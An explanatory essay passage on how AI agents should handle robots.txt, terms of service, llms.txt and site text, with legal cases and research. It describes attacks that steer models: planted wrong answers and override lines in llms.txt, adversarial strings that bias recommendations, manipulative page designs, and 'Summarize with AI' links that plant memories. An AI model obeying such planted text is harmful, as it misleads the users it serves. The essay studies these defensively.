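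Perplexity argued that Amazon was really worried that its customers would see fewer advertisements. According to FindLaw, Amazon disputed this and said it was concerned about a degraded shopping experience. Amazon may have had both concerns. It sells placement in its search results and has released its own shopping agents, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether a rival's agent serves customers badly.

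### Back to contract law

On September 21, 2026, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The judges had limited their ruling to the record before them, so a different record could lead to a different ruling, even on hacking.

Amazon blocked Muse at the same time. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials, but Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

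Contract claims are also difficult for Amazon because its clearest contracts are with its customers, whom it would presumably rather not sue. It can close their accounts, though, and that threat may work better than a lawsuit. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked in comments added to McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself isn't liable. He expects courts to look closely at how much a vendor does for its users. At some undefined point the vendor will become legally responsible, and until courts define it, their decisions will be inconsistent and the cases expensive to defend.

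Goldman's example is *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands the murky facts, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to get scarce tickets, and relayed their requests through many addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. The case may be a close match for a vendor that both supplies an agent and helps it get past blocks.

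Server owners can also sue for **trespass to chattels**, which means interfering with somebody's physical property, here a server. eBay won such a case in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, an auction-comparison site whose software sent eBay up to 100,000 requests a day. California's highest court later narrowed the claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which required actual damage to the computer system or impairment of how it works. A vendor whose agents open millions of product pages might cause such harm, though a single agent opening one page does not.

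### What courts have made of robots.txt

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, argued in the combined New York copyright litigation against OpenAI (*In re OpenAI*) that OpenAI broke US copyright law by crawling pages that Ziff Davis's robots.txt disallowed. The law forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work, and Ziff Davis claimed that robots.txt was such a measure.

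In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Koster and colleagues had made much the same point in the standard. The decision concerns one provision of copyright law, so in other kinds of case a Disallow line could still help to prove that a company knew what the site owner wanted.

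**Reddit v. Anthropic** tests whether a site has a better chance with claims based on its terms. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had breached Reddit's user agreement by training on users' posts, and that Anthropic's bots had continued to visit the site, more than 100,000 times, after the company said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. Reddit also sued for trespass and unjust enrichment but not for copyright infringement, probably because users own their posts and Reddit only has a license to them.

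The parties first fought over which court should hear the case. Anthropic moved it to federal court and argued that Reddit's claims were copyright claims under another name. That argument is a serious problem for terms of service generally, because US copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to the same thing. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California threw out claims over the scraping of posts on X partly for this reason. The judge reasoned that a platform could otherwise set up a private copyright system over material that other people had written. A clause that forbids copying public posts is much more vulnerable to this argument than one that forbids software to place orders, because placing an order copies nothing that copyright protects.

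### Machine-readable opt-outs in Europe

European Union law gives some site signals direct legal effect, but only over copying. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, which is widely taken to include much of AI training. Copyright holders can opt out by reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", and a company then needs their permission. Under Article 3, research organizations and cultural heritage institutions may mine works for scientific research even if the copyright holder objects.

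The law is unsettled on how easy the reservation must be for a machine to read. The directive's preamble lists a site's terms and conditions as one possible way to make it. In September 2024 a Hamburg court, in a photographer's case against the dataset maker LAION, suggested that a sentence in ordinary English might be enough, because modern AI can understand it. In December 2025 the appeals court did not accept the sentence as machine-readable for copying done in 2021. A court could decide differently about copying done today, because a company that sells language models would have trouble arguing that its software can't read the sentence.

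The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with these reservations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do this. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and to respecting other widely used machine-readable signals. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon signed the code, and Meta refused.

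The code thus treats a Disallow line as a statement about copyright, which Koster never intended. An owner who only wanted to reduce the load on a server may be reserving rights by accident. The shared training token of October 2026 fits Article 4 better, since owners who use it are clearly referring to training. Neither Article 4 nor the code's robots.txt commitment offers much guidance on an agent that buys a lens, or a fetcher that opens one page to answer a question, because the commitment covers crawlers that gather training data.

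### Legal access and fair treatment

Suppose a forum run by volunteers has "Please, no AI agents" at the top of every page, and an agent in a user's own browser reads one public thread there. In the western United States, the agent has probably not broken any hacking law, and it has done no measurable harm to the server. If nobody clicked to accept any terms, there may be no contract either. But the volunteers have clearly asked agents to stay away, and they may have spent months dealing with automated posts. The user may have a good reason for wanting the thread read anyway, but legality alone does not justify ignoring the request.

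In the two appeals court cases, Power and Perplexity each carried on with their users' consent after a website had told them to stop. Whether a criminal statute applies can depend on which computer sent the request, but that has almost no bearing on whether the website was treated fairly. The Perplexity ruling doesn't justify the company's decision not to identify the Assistant, which needs a separate defense.

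Terms can also claim too much. A shop might forbid visitors from comparing its prices with a competitor's, which would put a customer who checked both sites in breach. Nobody can study the terms of every site before opening it. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard terms that stop customers from posting honest reviews, and the EU directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they would prevent the research mining that Article 3 allows. Goldman argues that server operators need legal power to fend off attacks, but that they will also overclaim whatever power the law gives them.

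An agent that finds a clause against agents should therefore consider what the clause protects and how directly the site's owner has addressed visits like this one. It should also consider that the account belongs to the user. If Amazon's popup appears while an agent is buying a lens, it is the user who agreed to the Conditions of Use and who could lose their order history and payment method. The agent should stop, show the user the notice, and leave the purchase for the user to finish by hand.

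## Site text that tries to steer the agent

Robots.txt rules, training labels and clauses against agents are meant to limit what software does. Other site text is meant to get an agent to do something, such as read a certain page first, use a price feed or recommend the shop. Some of these requests help the agent's user, and others work against the user's interests.

Suppose a lens shop publishes this file for AI agents:

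```
# Harbor Optics

> New and second-hand camera lenses. Prices in US dollars.

A site owner may include text telling AI agents to send repair requests through /repairs instead of the contact form, to use the price feed instead of loading product pages, or to recommend Harbor Optics first when users ask about lenses.

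## Shop

- [Price feed](https://harbor.example/prices.json): lenses in stock
- [Returns](https://harbor.example/returns.md): deadlines and postage

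## Optional

- [Our history](https://harbor.example/history.md)
```

The line about repairs helps the user, whose request might otherwise sit in the wrong inbox. The line about the price feed helps the shop by reducing the load on its server, and normally has no downside for the user. The line about recommendations helps the shop but hurts the user, because someone who asks for the best lens for their money would get Harbor's lens whether or not it was the best. All three are polite instructions in plain English, so an agent has to tell them apart by who benefits.

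The agent should still briefly check requests like the one about the feed. A feed may leave out customer reviews or second-hand stock, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which the interface a shop offered changed how well agents performed. If the feed has what the user needs, the agent should use it.

### llms.txt

Harbor's file follows a format called llms.txt. In */llms.txt*, Howard (2024), a co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, proposed that sites publish a short file to help language models use them. The file is written in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. Howard argued that ordinary web pages bury their information in navigation, advertisements and scripts, and that most sites are too large for a model to read whole.

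Only the title is required. A summary can follow, then free text, then sections of links with a short note on each. By convention, an agent that is short of context space can skip a section headed "Optional". A file covers the pages below it, so one at /docs/ describes only the documentation. Howard expected agents to open the file when helping a user with a question about the site.

Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file depend heavily on which sites are counted. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found the file on 28% of domains using the analytics service of Ahrefs, a marketing software company whose customers care more than most about search traffic. According to PPC Land (2026), Originality.ai tracked more than 3 million sites and found 36,120 files in May 2026, or about 1%, up from 4,088 a year earlier. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*,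 surveyed about four million domains and found that the newer AI permission files were catching on mainly among technology sites, while robots.txt remained dominant. They also found llms.txt files that link to pages the same site's access rules block. Agents that follow those links get conflicting signals from the same owner, perhaps because a plugin wrote one of the files.

#### Whether AI services read it

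Linehan checked the May 2026 traffic of the roughly 38,000 domains with an llms.txt file and found that 97% had received no requests for it. Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests that did arrive. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requested the file more often than any AI search bot or assistant. No AI bot requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist, which suggests that AI tools open the file only when a link or an instruction points them to it. Howard's revised proposal from August 2026, *The /llms.txt file, v2*, recommends that every page link to the llms.txt file that covers it, which should help AI tools find the file.

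Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, report that Borysenko gave 15 AI tools the address of a page three times each, and the server's log showed no request for llms.txt in any of the 45 trials. Google says its search engine ignores the file when ranking pages.

However, server logs are an imperfect measure. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that xAI's fetcher sends the User-Agent strings of ordinary browsers, so counting requests by agent name would miss it. They also found that OpenAI's service fetches some file formats and then drops them before answering, so a logged request does not prove that a model read anything.

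llms.txt is most useful for software documentation, where a coding agent may need the details of one function from a thousand-page manual. Howard says agents use the files most for this, and Linehan's figures for Claude Code are consistent with that. A shop has much less reason to publish the file in the hope of appearing in chatbot answers.

#### What the files contain

Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files. Software templates produced about two thirds of them, and the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. Nearly a quarter had no links, though the format is meant to list links. About 45% mentioned the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI applications call outside services, almost always because Wix inserts a line with the address of such a service. The most common message in these files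 is therefore a site builder's request that agents call its service, and many of the businesses named at the top may not know it is there.

Some site owners put crawler rules in llms.txt. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files that denied access to its crawler, CCBot. It could check robots.txt for 31 of those sites, and none blocked CCBot there. Crawlers are not required to read llms.txt, so the rules in those files do not opt the sites out of crawling.

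Steering at the user's expense was rare. Common Crawl's report *What is actually inside llms.txt* lists 436 files with wording such as "always mention", 65 with "always recommend" and two with instructions to leave out competitors. Only four files contained an actual attempt to override the model's instructions, and their writers were joking, making a point or testing for security bugs. One had a line telling the model that it was now a dog and should bark. The method matched fixed phrases, so it missed anything subtler.

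The files could do more harm than they do now. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 24 factual questions about eight software companies. Every prompt included a passage with the right answer and an instruction to treat retrieved material as untrusted. In one condition, the prompt also included an llms.txt-style file with a planted wrong answer. The model gave the wrong answer to 21 of the 24 questions, and one more response was unclear. When software removed the file's prose and kept only its links to the company's own site, the planted answers disappeared. Stronger models may well resist better, but removing the prose doesn't depend on the model.

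### Pages written to win over a model

Most attempts to influence AI systems are in ordinary web pages. In a paper first posted in 2023, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues called this practice **generative engine optimization**, or GEO, after search engine optimization. They built a set of 10,000 queries and a system that answered each one from the top five search results. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured how much of the answer came from it, giving more weight to text near the top. Adding quotations, statistics or citations raised a page's share by roughly 30 to 40%. Repeating keywords, an old way to rank higher in search engines, had little effect.

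Readers benefit when a shop adds real measurements of a lens's sharpness, but unless the system checks them, a shop that makes up its measurements gets the same reward.

Later tests of GEO were less encouraging. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto and colleagues tried GEO methods on question answering and product recommendation, and varied how many competing pages used them. Most methods were largely ineffective, and many made a page do worse. Ordinary search optimization, which gets a page placed earlier in the material the model reads, worked much better. The gains from a method shrank as more pages adopted it.

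Text tuned to a particular model is more powerful. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) wrote a catalog of fictional coffee machines and asked a model for recommendations. They used an algorithm to find a string of characters that, when added to one machine's description, made the model more likely to recommend it. The string moved a machine that the model had seldom mentioned to the top of its list. Qian and colleagues summarize a newer test called SIREN, in which researchers edited one of the pages that two Claude models read before making a recommendation. The models ranked the option favored by the edited page first in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful texts worked again in about 80% of fresh sessions.

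Search engines offer some protection before a page reaches the model. Qian and colleagues cite a test in which nine AI search systems filtered out 99.78% of attempts across 1,000 pairs of queries and sites that used prohibited optimization tricks. But a filter for spam sites is unlikely to remove a real shop with a persuasive product page.

A page's visible design can also steer an agent. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang tested manipulative designs, such as misleading buttons and preselected extras, on 700 web tasks. The designs steered agents to the intended outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. More capable models were more susceptible. An agent buying a lens can therefore also buy preselected insurance that its user might have noticed and unticked.

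### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. A site that gets text into those notes can influence answers weeks later, when the user may have forgotten the visit.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to steer assistants. The button links to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and the link's address contains a prompt that the assistant loads when the user clicks. The prompt contains the request the user expects, to summarize the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source for, say, financial topics. Some prompts included whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

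Microsoft researchers looked at AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included health, finance and law. All were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools generate the buttons, so a marketing department can add one in minutes.

The count shows that companies are trying this, but Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in Copilot.

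The method is cleverer than a line on a web page because the shop's sentence arrives in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request. Training a model to distrust web pages therefore does not help much. The assistant's software can help by showing the whole prompt before sending it and by asking the user to confirm any new memory that came from a link. People can also look through their assistant's saved memories and delete entries they don't recognize.

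A planted memory can also lead an assistant to rely on more content than the company intended. Microsoft notes that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may treat strangers' comments there the same way.

### Traps for crawlers that ignore robots.txt

Some site owners steer crawlers into traps that waste their time. In January 2025, a programmer using the name Aaron B. released Nepenthes, which slowly serves an endless series of generated pages, each with dozens of links that lead only to more such pages. It can also fill the pages with nonsense text to spoil AI training data.

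Cloudflare released a milder version, AI Labyrinth, two months later. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an AI scraper, it adds links, invisible to people, that lead to AI-written pages about real scientific facts unrelated to the site. Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into such a maze, so it treats any visitor that does as a bot and uses what it learns to recognize other bots.

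Owners can set such a trap fairly by disallowing the maze's path in robots.txt, so that crawlers that obey the file, such as Googlebot, stay out. Without that rule, the trap catches them too. Aaron B. warns that Nepenthes cannot distinguish search crawlers from AI crawlers, so a site that runs it will probably disappear from search results. Generating the pages also puts a load on the owner's server.

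Honest agents can still end up in a maze, especially user-triggered fetchers and browser agents that don't read robots.txt. An agent that works from screenshots will not see a hidden link, but one that reads the page's code will, and may take it for a promising source. A research agent limited to 50 pages that uses 20 of them in a maze has 30 left for the user's question, and may quote something irrelevant from the maze. The site may also start blocking the agent. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, blocking its address could affect other people who use the same assistant.

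An agent can protect itself by checking robots.txt, skipping links that a person couldn't see, and leaving a site when several pages in a row are unrelated to its task.

### Using the facts without taking the orders

An agent can handle text that tries to steer it in four steps:

1. **Take the factual content.** Prices, stock, return deadlines and the address of the right form are useful whoever wrote them.
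2. **Ask whether the user would endorse acting on each request**, if they could see the line and knew who had written it. Most people would happily let an agent use the repairs form. Few would want a shop to choose its own ranking or write to their assistant's memory.
3. **Check claims that matter against a source the site does not control.** Citing the right page is not a check. In Qian and colleagues' test, eight of the wrong answers cited the page that contradicted them.
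4. **Tell the user if the text affected the result.**

Suppose a user asks for a new 50mm lens for at most $400, including delivery but not sales tax. Two shops have it. One of them, Harbor, now also claims in its file that it is the state's only authorized dealer.

| | Northlight Cameras | Harbor Optics |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $389 | $369 |
| Delivery | Free | "Calculated at checkout" |
| Returns | 30 days | 14 days |
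| Text aimed at agents | None | Use the price feed; recommend Harbor first; only authorized dealer in the state |

The agent takes the prices and return terms from both shops. It uses Harbor's feed, as asked, and checks one price against the product page. It ignores the request to recommend Harbor first because that request contains no information about the lens.

The claim about being the only authorized dealer is different, because it could affect the user's warranty. The agent checks the manufacturer's list of dealers and finds both shops on it. The claim is false, so the agent leaves it out of the comparison and has a reason to be careful with Harbor's other unsupported claims.

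Harbor is still the cheaper shop if its delivery costs less than $20. Between $20 and $31, it costs more than Northlight but fits the budget, and above $31 it goes over the limit. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues could work out the full cost of a purchase from the published terms at only 18 of 330 merchants, though in their study the missing item was most often tax. The agent shouldn't guess the delivery charge. It also shouldn't reject Harbor as punishment for a pushy file that a plugin or a marketing agency may have written, because the user wants a lens at a good price.

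The agent recommends Northlight at $389 and says that Harbor would be cheaper if delivery cost less than $20. It adds that Harbor wrongly claims to be the only authorized dealer, since the user may see that claim too. It can leave out the request to recommend Harbor first, because that request didn't affect the recommendation.

If the manufacturer's list had included only Harbor, the agent might have recommended Harbor after all, because a lens from Northlight might have come without a warranty. It should then tell the user that it learned of the issue from Harbor's own file and confirmed it with the manufacturer's list.

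## Weighing a site's wishes against the user's goal

An agent can harmlessly ignore a shop's demand to come first in every recommendation. A request to stay away is harder to judge, because the owner may have a good reason for it and the user may have a good reason to want the page anyway. Suppose a magazine's robots.txt disallows its lens reviews, and a reader asks an assistant to summarize one. The law rarely settles such a case, so the assistant's developers need to decide how much the magazine's wish should count.

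### Obey, weigh or disregard

The most deferential view is that an agent should obey a site's stated wishes unless it has a strong reason not to. Amazon argues along these lines that shopping apps should respect a company's decision not to take part. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude-User honors robots.txt even though a person has asked for the page.

The best argument for obeying a site's wishes is that the owner knows things the agent can't learn from one line of text, such as what the server costs to run and what the site has promised its writers. The agent also works for the user, who gains from the visit, so it is likely to underestimate how much the owner would mind.

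Obeying sites' wishes has also worked well. As Kozak explained in Techdirt, robots.txt solved a coordination problem by letting search engines do something useful for everyone, including publishers, without breaking the sites they visited. This probably worked because crawler operators did not decide anew at each site whether to comply.

The phrase "strong reason" is unclear. If only an emergency qualifies, agents have to obey outdated rules that somebody forgot to delete. If a rule being outdated also qualifies, agents already have to judge what each rule is worth.

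One position is that an agent should treat a Disallow line as evidence of the site owner's interest and weigh that interest against what the user needs. No large vendor has announced this as its policy on robots.txt, but it is the most natural reading of how Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to treat third parties, and the Internet Archive acted on something like it years before AI agents existed. Weighing makes sense because the same line can protect a struggling server or serve no purpose. The drawback is that site owners can't predict how an agent will apply their rules, and two assistants may treat the same site differently on the same day.

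Perplexity and Google generally disregard robots.txt when a person asked for the page, relying on the old idea that a browser serves its user. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Knight Institute filed in the Amazon appeal, offers a careful defense of a similar idea. It argues that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it accesses information the user is allowed to see, at the user's request and with their consent. It adds that most automated research methods do only what a person could do by hand, and it quotes a federal court that compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

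If an agent ignores the file, users get the same answer every time, and an owner determined to keep agents out can still block them at the server. But the ACLU was arguing about hacking law, and someone can oppose prosecuting people for ignoring a notice while still thinking a considerate visitor would heed it. The justification that "a person asked" also puts no limit on the number of requests, since one sentence from a user can set off one or 50,000.

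### What the model developers' documents imply

When users' wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Anthropic's constitution says Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others". Its considerations for weighing a possible harm include how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether Claude would be its direct cause, and how much difference Claude's help makes. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice.

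Those passages do not discuss robots.txt or terms of service, so applying them to a website's owner is an inference. Requesting one public page scores low on nearly every item in Anthropic's list, while copying a whole forum scores much higher.

Three more of Anthropic's ideas carry over reasonably well, again by inference.

The constitution asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to pick the best response for all of them, because its choices are more like policies than individual decisions. Anthropic had users' intentions in mind, but the exercise suits websites even better, because a visit that doesn't burden a site on its own may burden it considerably when Claude makes the same visit for many users.

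Claude should follow an operator's odd, unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, and give less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. Operators get this benefit of the doubt because they have agreed to Anthropic's policies. Website owners have not, but an agent can still ask whether a puzzling Disallow line plausibly has a legitimate business reason, and usually it will.

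Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with. If that includes the people who run a server, Claude should not give a false name after being refused access, even if the other considerations favor it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built on five values, which ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. Two of these extend beyond the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those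 affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also revised its guidance on side effects (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). In March, it had already written that a model filling in the details of a task should carefully control its effects on the real world.

Applying these values to a website's owner requires another inference. The owner is plausibly one of "those affected", and 500 requests to a small server are plausibly a side effect. Whether obeying robots.txt is a relevant social norm is harder to say, because the norm developed among people who ran crawlers, and whether it extends to agents is disputed. OpenAI also calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, which suggests that an owner's interests limit how the model pursues the user's goal but do not compete with it on equal terms.

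In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A disallowed article that a user badly wants to read is a good example of a difficult case.

The two companies have similar principles on third parties, but their fetchers follow different policies on robots.txt. General principles evidently don't settle how much weight to give a Disallow line.

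### What gives a rule weight

The agent should first consider the site owner's probable reason for the request. The same reason can matter a great deal when the agent fetches many pages and hardly at all when it fetches one.

| Probable reason | One page for one user | Thousands of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Server load | Next to no cost | A real cost, especially for a small site |
| Lost income | One missed visit | Much of the site's audience, if many agents do it |
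| Privacy of people on the site | Little risk if the page is public | Serious, and the user can't consent for them |
| Security | Little risk from reading, more from logging in or posting | Hard to tell from an attack |
| Shutting out rivals or critics | No loss the owner can fairly complain about | Depends on who is collecting, and why |

An agent usually has to guess the reason for a rule, but the rule itself often contains a clue. A line that disallows /search is probably there to protect the server, because every search uses the database and a crawler can generate searches endlessly. A group for GPTBot is almost certainly meant to limit AI training. A rule that covers members' profile pages is probably there to protect the members. When there is no clue, the agent does best to assume the owner has a legitimate reason, since most do.

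#### Age and precision

Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive and has dealt with robots.txt for 30 years, wrote that a technical person often adds a rule to deal with a temporary problem and nobody withdraws it (*prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a 2025 message to the IETF's mailing list on AI preferences). His example is a robot exclusion on a part of the Library of Congress's website that held public domain material. The exclusion was not the Library's policy, but a deputy librarian of Congress tried repeatedly to have it removed and failed.

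Kahle also recalled that in 1994 the file was meant to stop robots from accidentally moving the cameras on websites that showed a coffee pot, or from modifying mailing lists. Later, on platforms such as Geocities and Facebook, one file covered millions of authors, which in Kahle's view gave the platforms power they should not have.

The more exactly a rule describes the visit in question, the more it should count. "Disallow: /" under a wildcard is the least specific, since it applies to every page and to any bot the file doesn't name. A group for Claude-User is narrower because it covers an assistant opening a page for a person, and "no orders without human review" covers a single action. An agent can also estimate a rule's age from the names in it. A group for GPTBot can't be older than August 2023, when OpenAI published the name, while a wildcard line could date from any year since 1994.

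Web archives acted on this problem first. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, used to apply robots.txt retroactively, so a new file on a site also hid the old copies. If a company closed and a domain dealer took over its address and blocked robots, years of the company's pages disappeared from public view. By early 2017 the Archive had stopped consulting the file for US government and military sites. That April the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, announced that the Archive was looking to do the same more widely, because rules written for search engines did not suit an archive.

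The Internet Archive kept accepting removal requests by email after it stopped following robots.txt, which people who cite it as a precedent for AI agents tend to leave out. Email requests were a better signal of owners' wishes than robots.txt, and they let owners who strongly objected still opt out. A vendor that ignores robots.txt and gives owners no working substitute has copied only half of what the Archive did. The Archive is also a nonprofit library that shows the whole page under its original address, so it is a weak precedent for a company whose answers replace the page.

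Kahle also urged the IETF to keep AI preferences out of robots.txt, arguing that they would turn it into a tool for making money from the web and invite governments to write it into law. This is harder to accept. The legal worry is fair, but he complains that the file's rules are old and vague, and a preference that names AI training is neither. It would also give agents less excuse to guess what the site's owner wants.

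#### The user's side

How much the user loses by not seeing a page depends on why they want it and what else is available. For example, missing one opinion about a lens is a nuisance, but missing a recall notice for a child's car seat could be dangerous.

Often there is a less intrusive route, such as an official data feed, another site with the same facts, or the user opening the page in their own browser, which usually takes ten seconds and gives the owner the visit. When such a route exists, the site's rule is easy to follow, so ignoring it is harder to justify. Taking the article from somebody else's copy is more doubtful, because it spares the server but doesn't help an owner who was worried about losing readers.

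Asking whether a person could do the same by hand is a useful test for small tasks but a misleading one for large ones. Anybody can look at one public profile, but at a minute each, 50,000 profiles would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. People who posted those profiles have in effect relied on nobody having the time to do that. The court's comparison with a tape recorder therefore fits small-scale collection better than mass collection.

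This weighing applies to requests, not to technical blocks. A good reason for wanting a page does not entitle an agent to get past a login or a 403 page. The agent can tell the user what happened and look for another way to meet the user's goal.

### Free riders and overreaching owners

The best test of the three positions is what the web would look like if most agents followed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small review site has 100,000 readers a month and earns two cents in advertising from each, or $2,000 in total. Then 40,000 of those readers start asking an assistant about the site's reviews instead. If they click through at 0.27%, the rate TollBit found for AI services by the end of 2025, 108 of them visit. The site loses about $800 a month, and if its one writer costs $1,500, the remaining $1,200 is too little to keep it open.

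No single request caused this. Each answer cost the owner two cents, and almost anything a user wants is worth more than that, so an agent that weighs one visit at a time will take the page almost every time. Weighing works here only if the agent considers thousands of agents making the same choice, as in Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 users.

Ignoring robots.txt is worse, because it gives the vendor no reason to set any limit. Defenders of ignoring it would answer that ad blockers did not kill the web and that site owners can always block access, but blocking also keeps out other people. In August 2025 Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine from nearly everything except Reddit's home page, because it had found AI companies taking Reddit posts from the archive's copies. The block also affected people who used the archive to check what somebody had posted.

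Staying away from the review site, as it asks, is the best option here, but it won't help the writer much, because some of those 40,000 readers will get their answer from another site.

The opposite danger is that owners use notices to escape comparison or criticism. The ACLU and the Knight Institute describe how this happens. New York University's Ad Observatory gave volunteers a browser extension for sharing the political ads Facebook showed them. Meta threatened legal action and pointed to its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC condemned this and said the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over the scraping behind its reports on hate speech. A survey of 167 academics and researchers found that more than 100 studies of X, including research on child safety, had stalled,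 changed course or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit.

If agents always obeyed site notices, a company with something to hide could opt out of scrutiny by publishing a sentence. Agents that ignored notices would avoid this problem. Agents that weighed them would avoid it only if they could recognize a pretext, and Meta's case suggests that this will be difficult. Site owners do not write that they want to prevent criticism. Meta gave a respectable-sounding reason, and a model reading it would quite possibly have believed it.

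Each of the simple rules fails one of the tests badly. Weighing can pass both, but only if it starts from fixed defaults that don't vary from one run to the next. A sensible version would defer strongly to a site's rule when the rule specifically covers the kind of visit the agent is making, when the task covers many pages, or when the agent would log in, post or buy. It would defer weakly when a general rule conflicts with one person's request for one public page. It would be suspicious of a rule whose main effect is to keep users from their own data or from facts that would embarrass the site's owner.

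### Five cases

| Task | If the agent obeys | If it disregards the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize one disallowed article | Skips it | Fetches it | Fetch under a general rule, but not if the rule names user-triggered fetchers |
| Compare prices when one shop bans agents | Leaves the shop out | Includes it | Leave it out, say so and link to it |
| Export the user's own records | Uses only an official export | Copies them | Try the official export, then copy them |
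| Read health guidance on a site that disallows all robots | Probably reads it, as a strong reason | Reads it | Read it |
| Collect 50,000 profiles | Declines | Collects them | Decline |

#### One disallowed article

Suppose a user pastes a link to a lens review and wants a summary. The magazine's robots.txt disallows /reviews/ for every robot, with no comment explaining why. A general rule like that is weak evidence that the magazine objects to a visit the user asked for, so the assistant should fetch the page, keep the summary short enough that the review is still worth reading, and link to it.

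If the file instead disallows ChatGPT-User or Claude-User by name, the assistant should not fetch the article. It should tell the reader why and offer to summarize the text if they open the article and paste it in. The reader ends up with the same summary, and the magazine gets a visit, an ad view and a chance to sell a subscription, which may be what it wanted.

Many thoughtful people would fetch the page in both versions. They argue that a reader who pastes a link has already decided to visit, and that a magazine has no more right to refuse the reader's assistant than to refuse the reader's glasses. This is a good objection, but it is weaker if the assistant's vendor has promised site owners, as Anthropic has, that the line will work.

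#### Prices at a shop that bans agents

A user wants the cheapest 50mm lens from five shops, one of which forbids LLM-driven bots in both its robots.txt and its user agreement. The rule is recent and clearly covers the user's agent. The owner's reason for it is less persuasive, because checking one price puts little burden on the shop, and the ban benefits the shop by making its prices harder to compare. Comparing prices helps shoppers. The ACLU, for example, points to a lawsuit alleging that Amazon inflated list prices to make its Prime Day discounts look better.

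If a user asks an agent to compare prices at five shops and one of them bans agents, the agent should compare the other four, say which shop is missing and why, and link to it. The user can check that shop in under a minute, and the shop may lose the sale because of its own ban. If the shop publishes a price feed for agents, the agent can use that. If the user already has the shop's page open, the agent can read the price off the screen without sending the shop another request, unless a notice on the page tells it to stop.

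This conclusion depends on bans being fairly rare. If four of the five shops had bans, an honest comparison would contain almost no prices, and the largest shops would gain most from that. The argument for reading single public prices despite a ban would then be much stronger. Some people already find it strong enough, because a price is a fact that the shop announces to everybody.

#### The user's own records

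A user is leaving a fitness app after eight years and wants their workout history. The app's terms forbid automated access, and it has no obvious way to download everything.

The agent should look for an official export first, because many services have one a few menus down. European users can also demand a copy of their personal data, which the company normally has to supply within a month. If the export is missing or leaves out most of the history, the agent may page through the account in the user's own browser, at about human speed, and copy only the user's records. A general ban on automated access probably wasn't written to stop customers from taking their records when they leave. If it was, it deserves less weight, because it protects the company from competition by making it harder for customers to leave.

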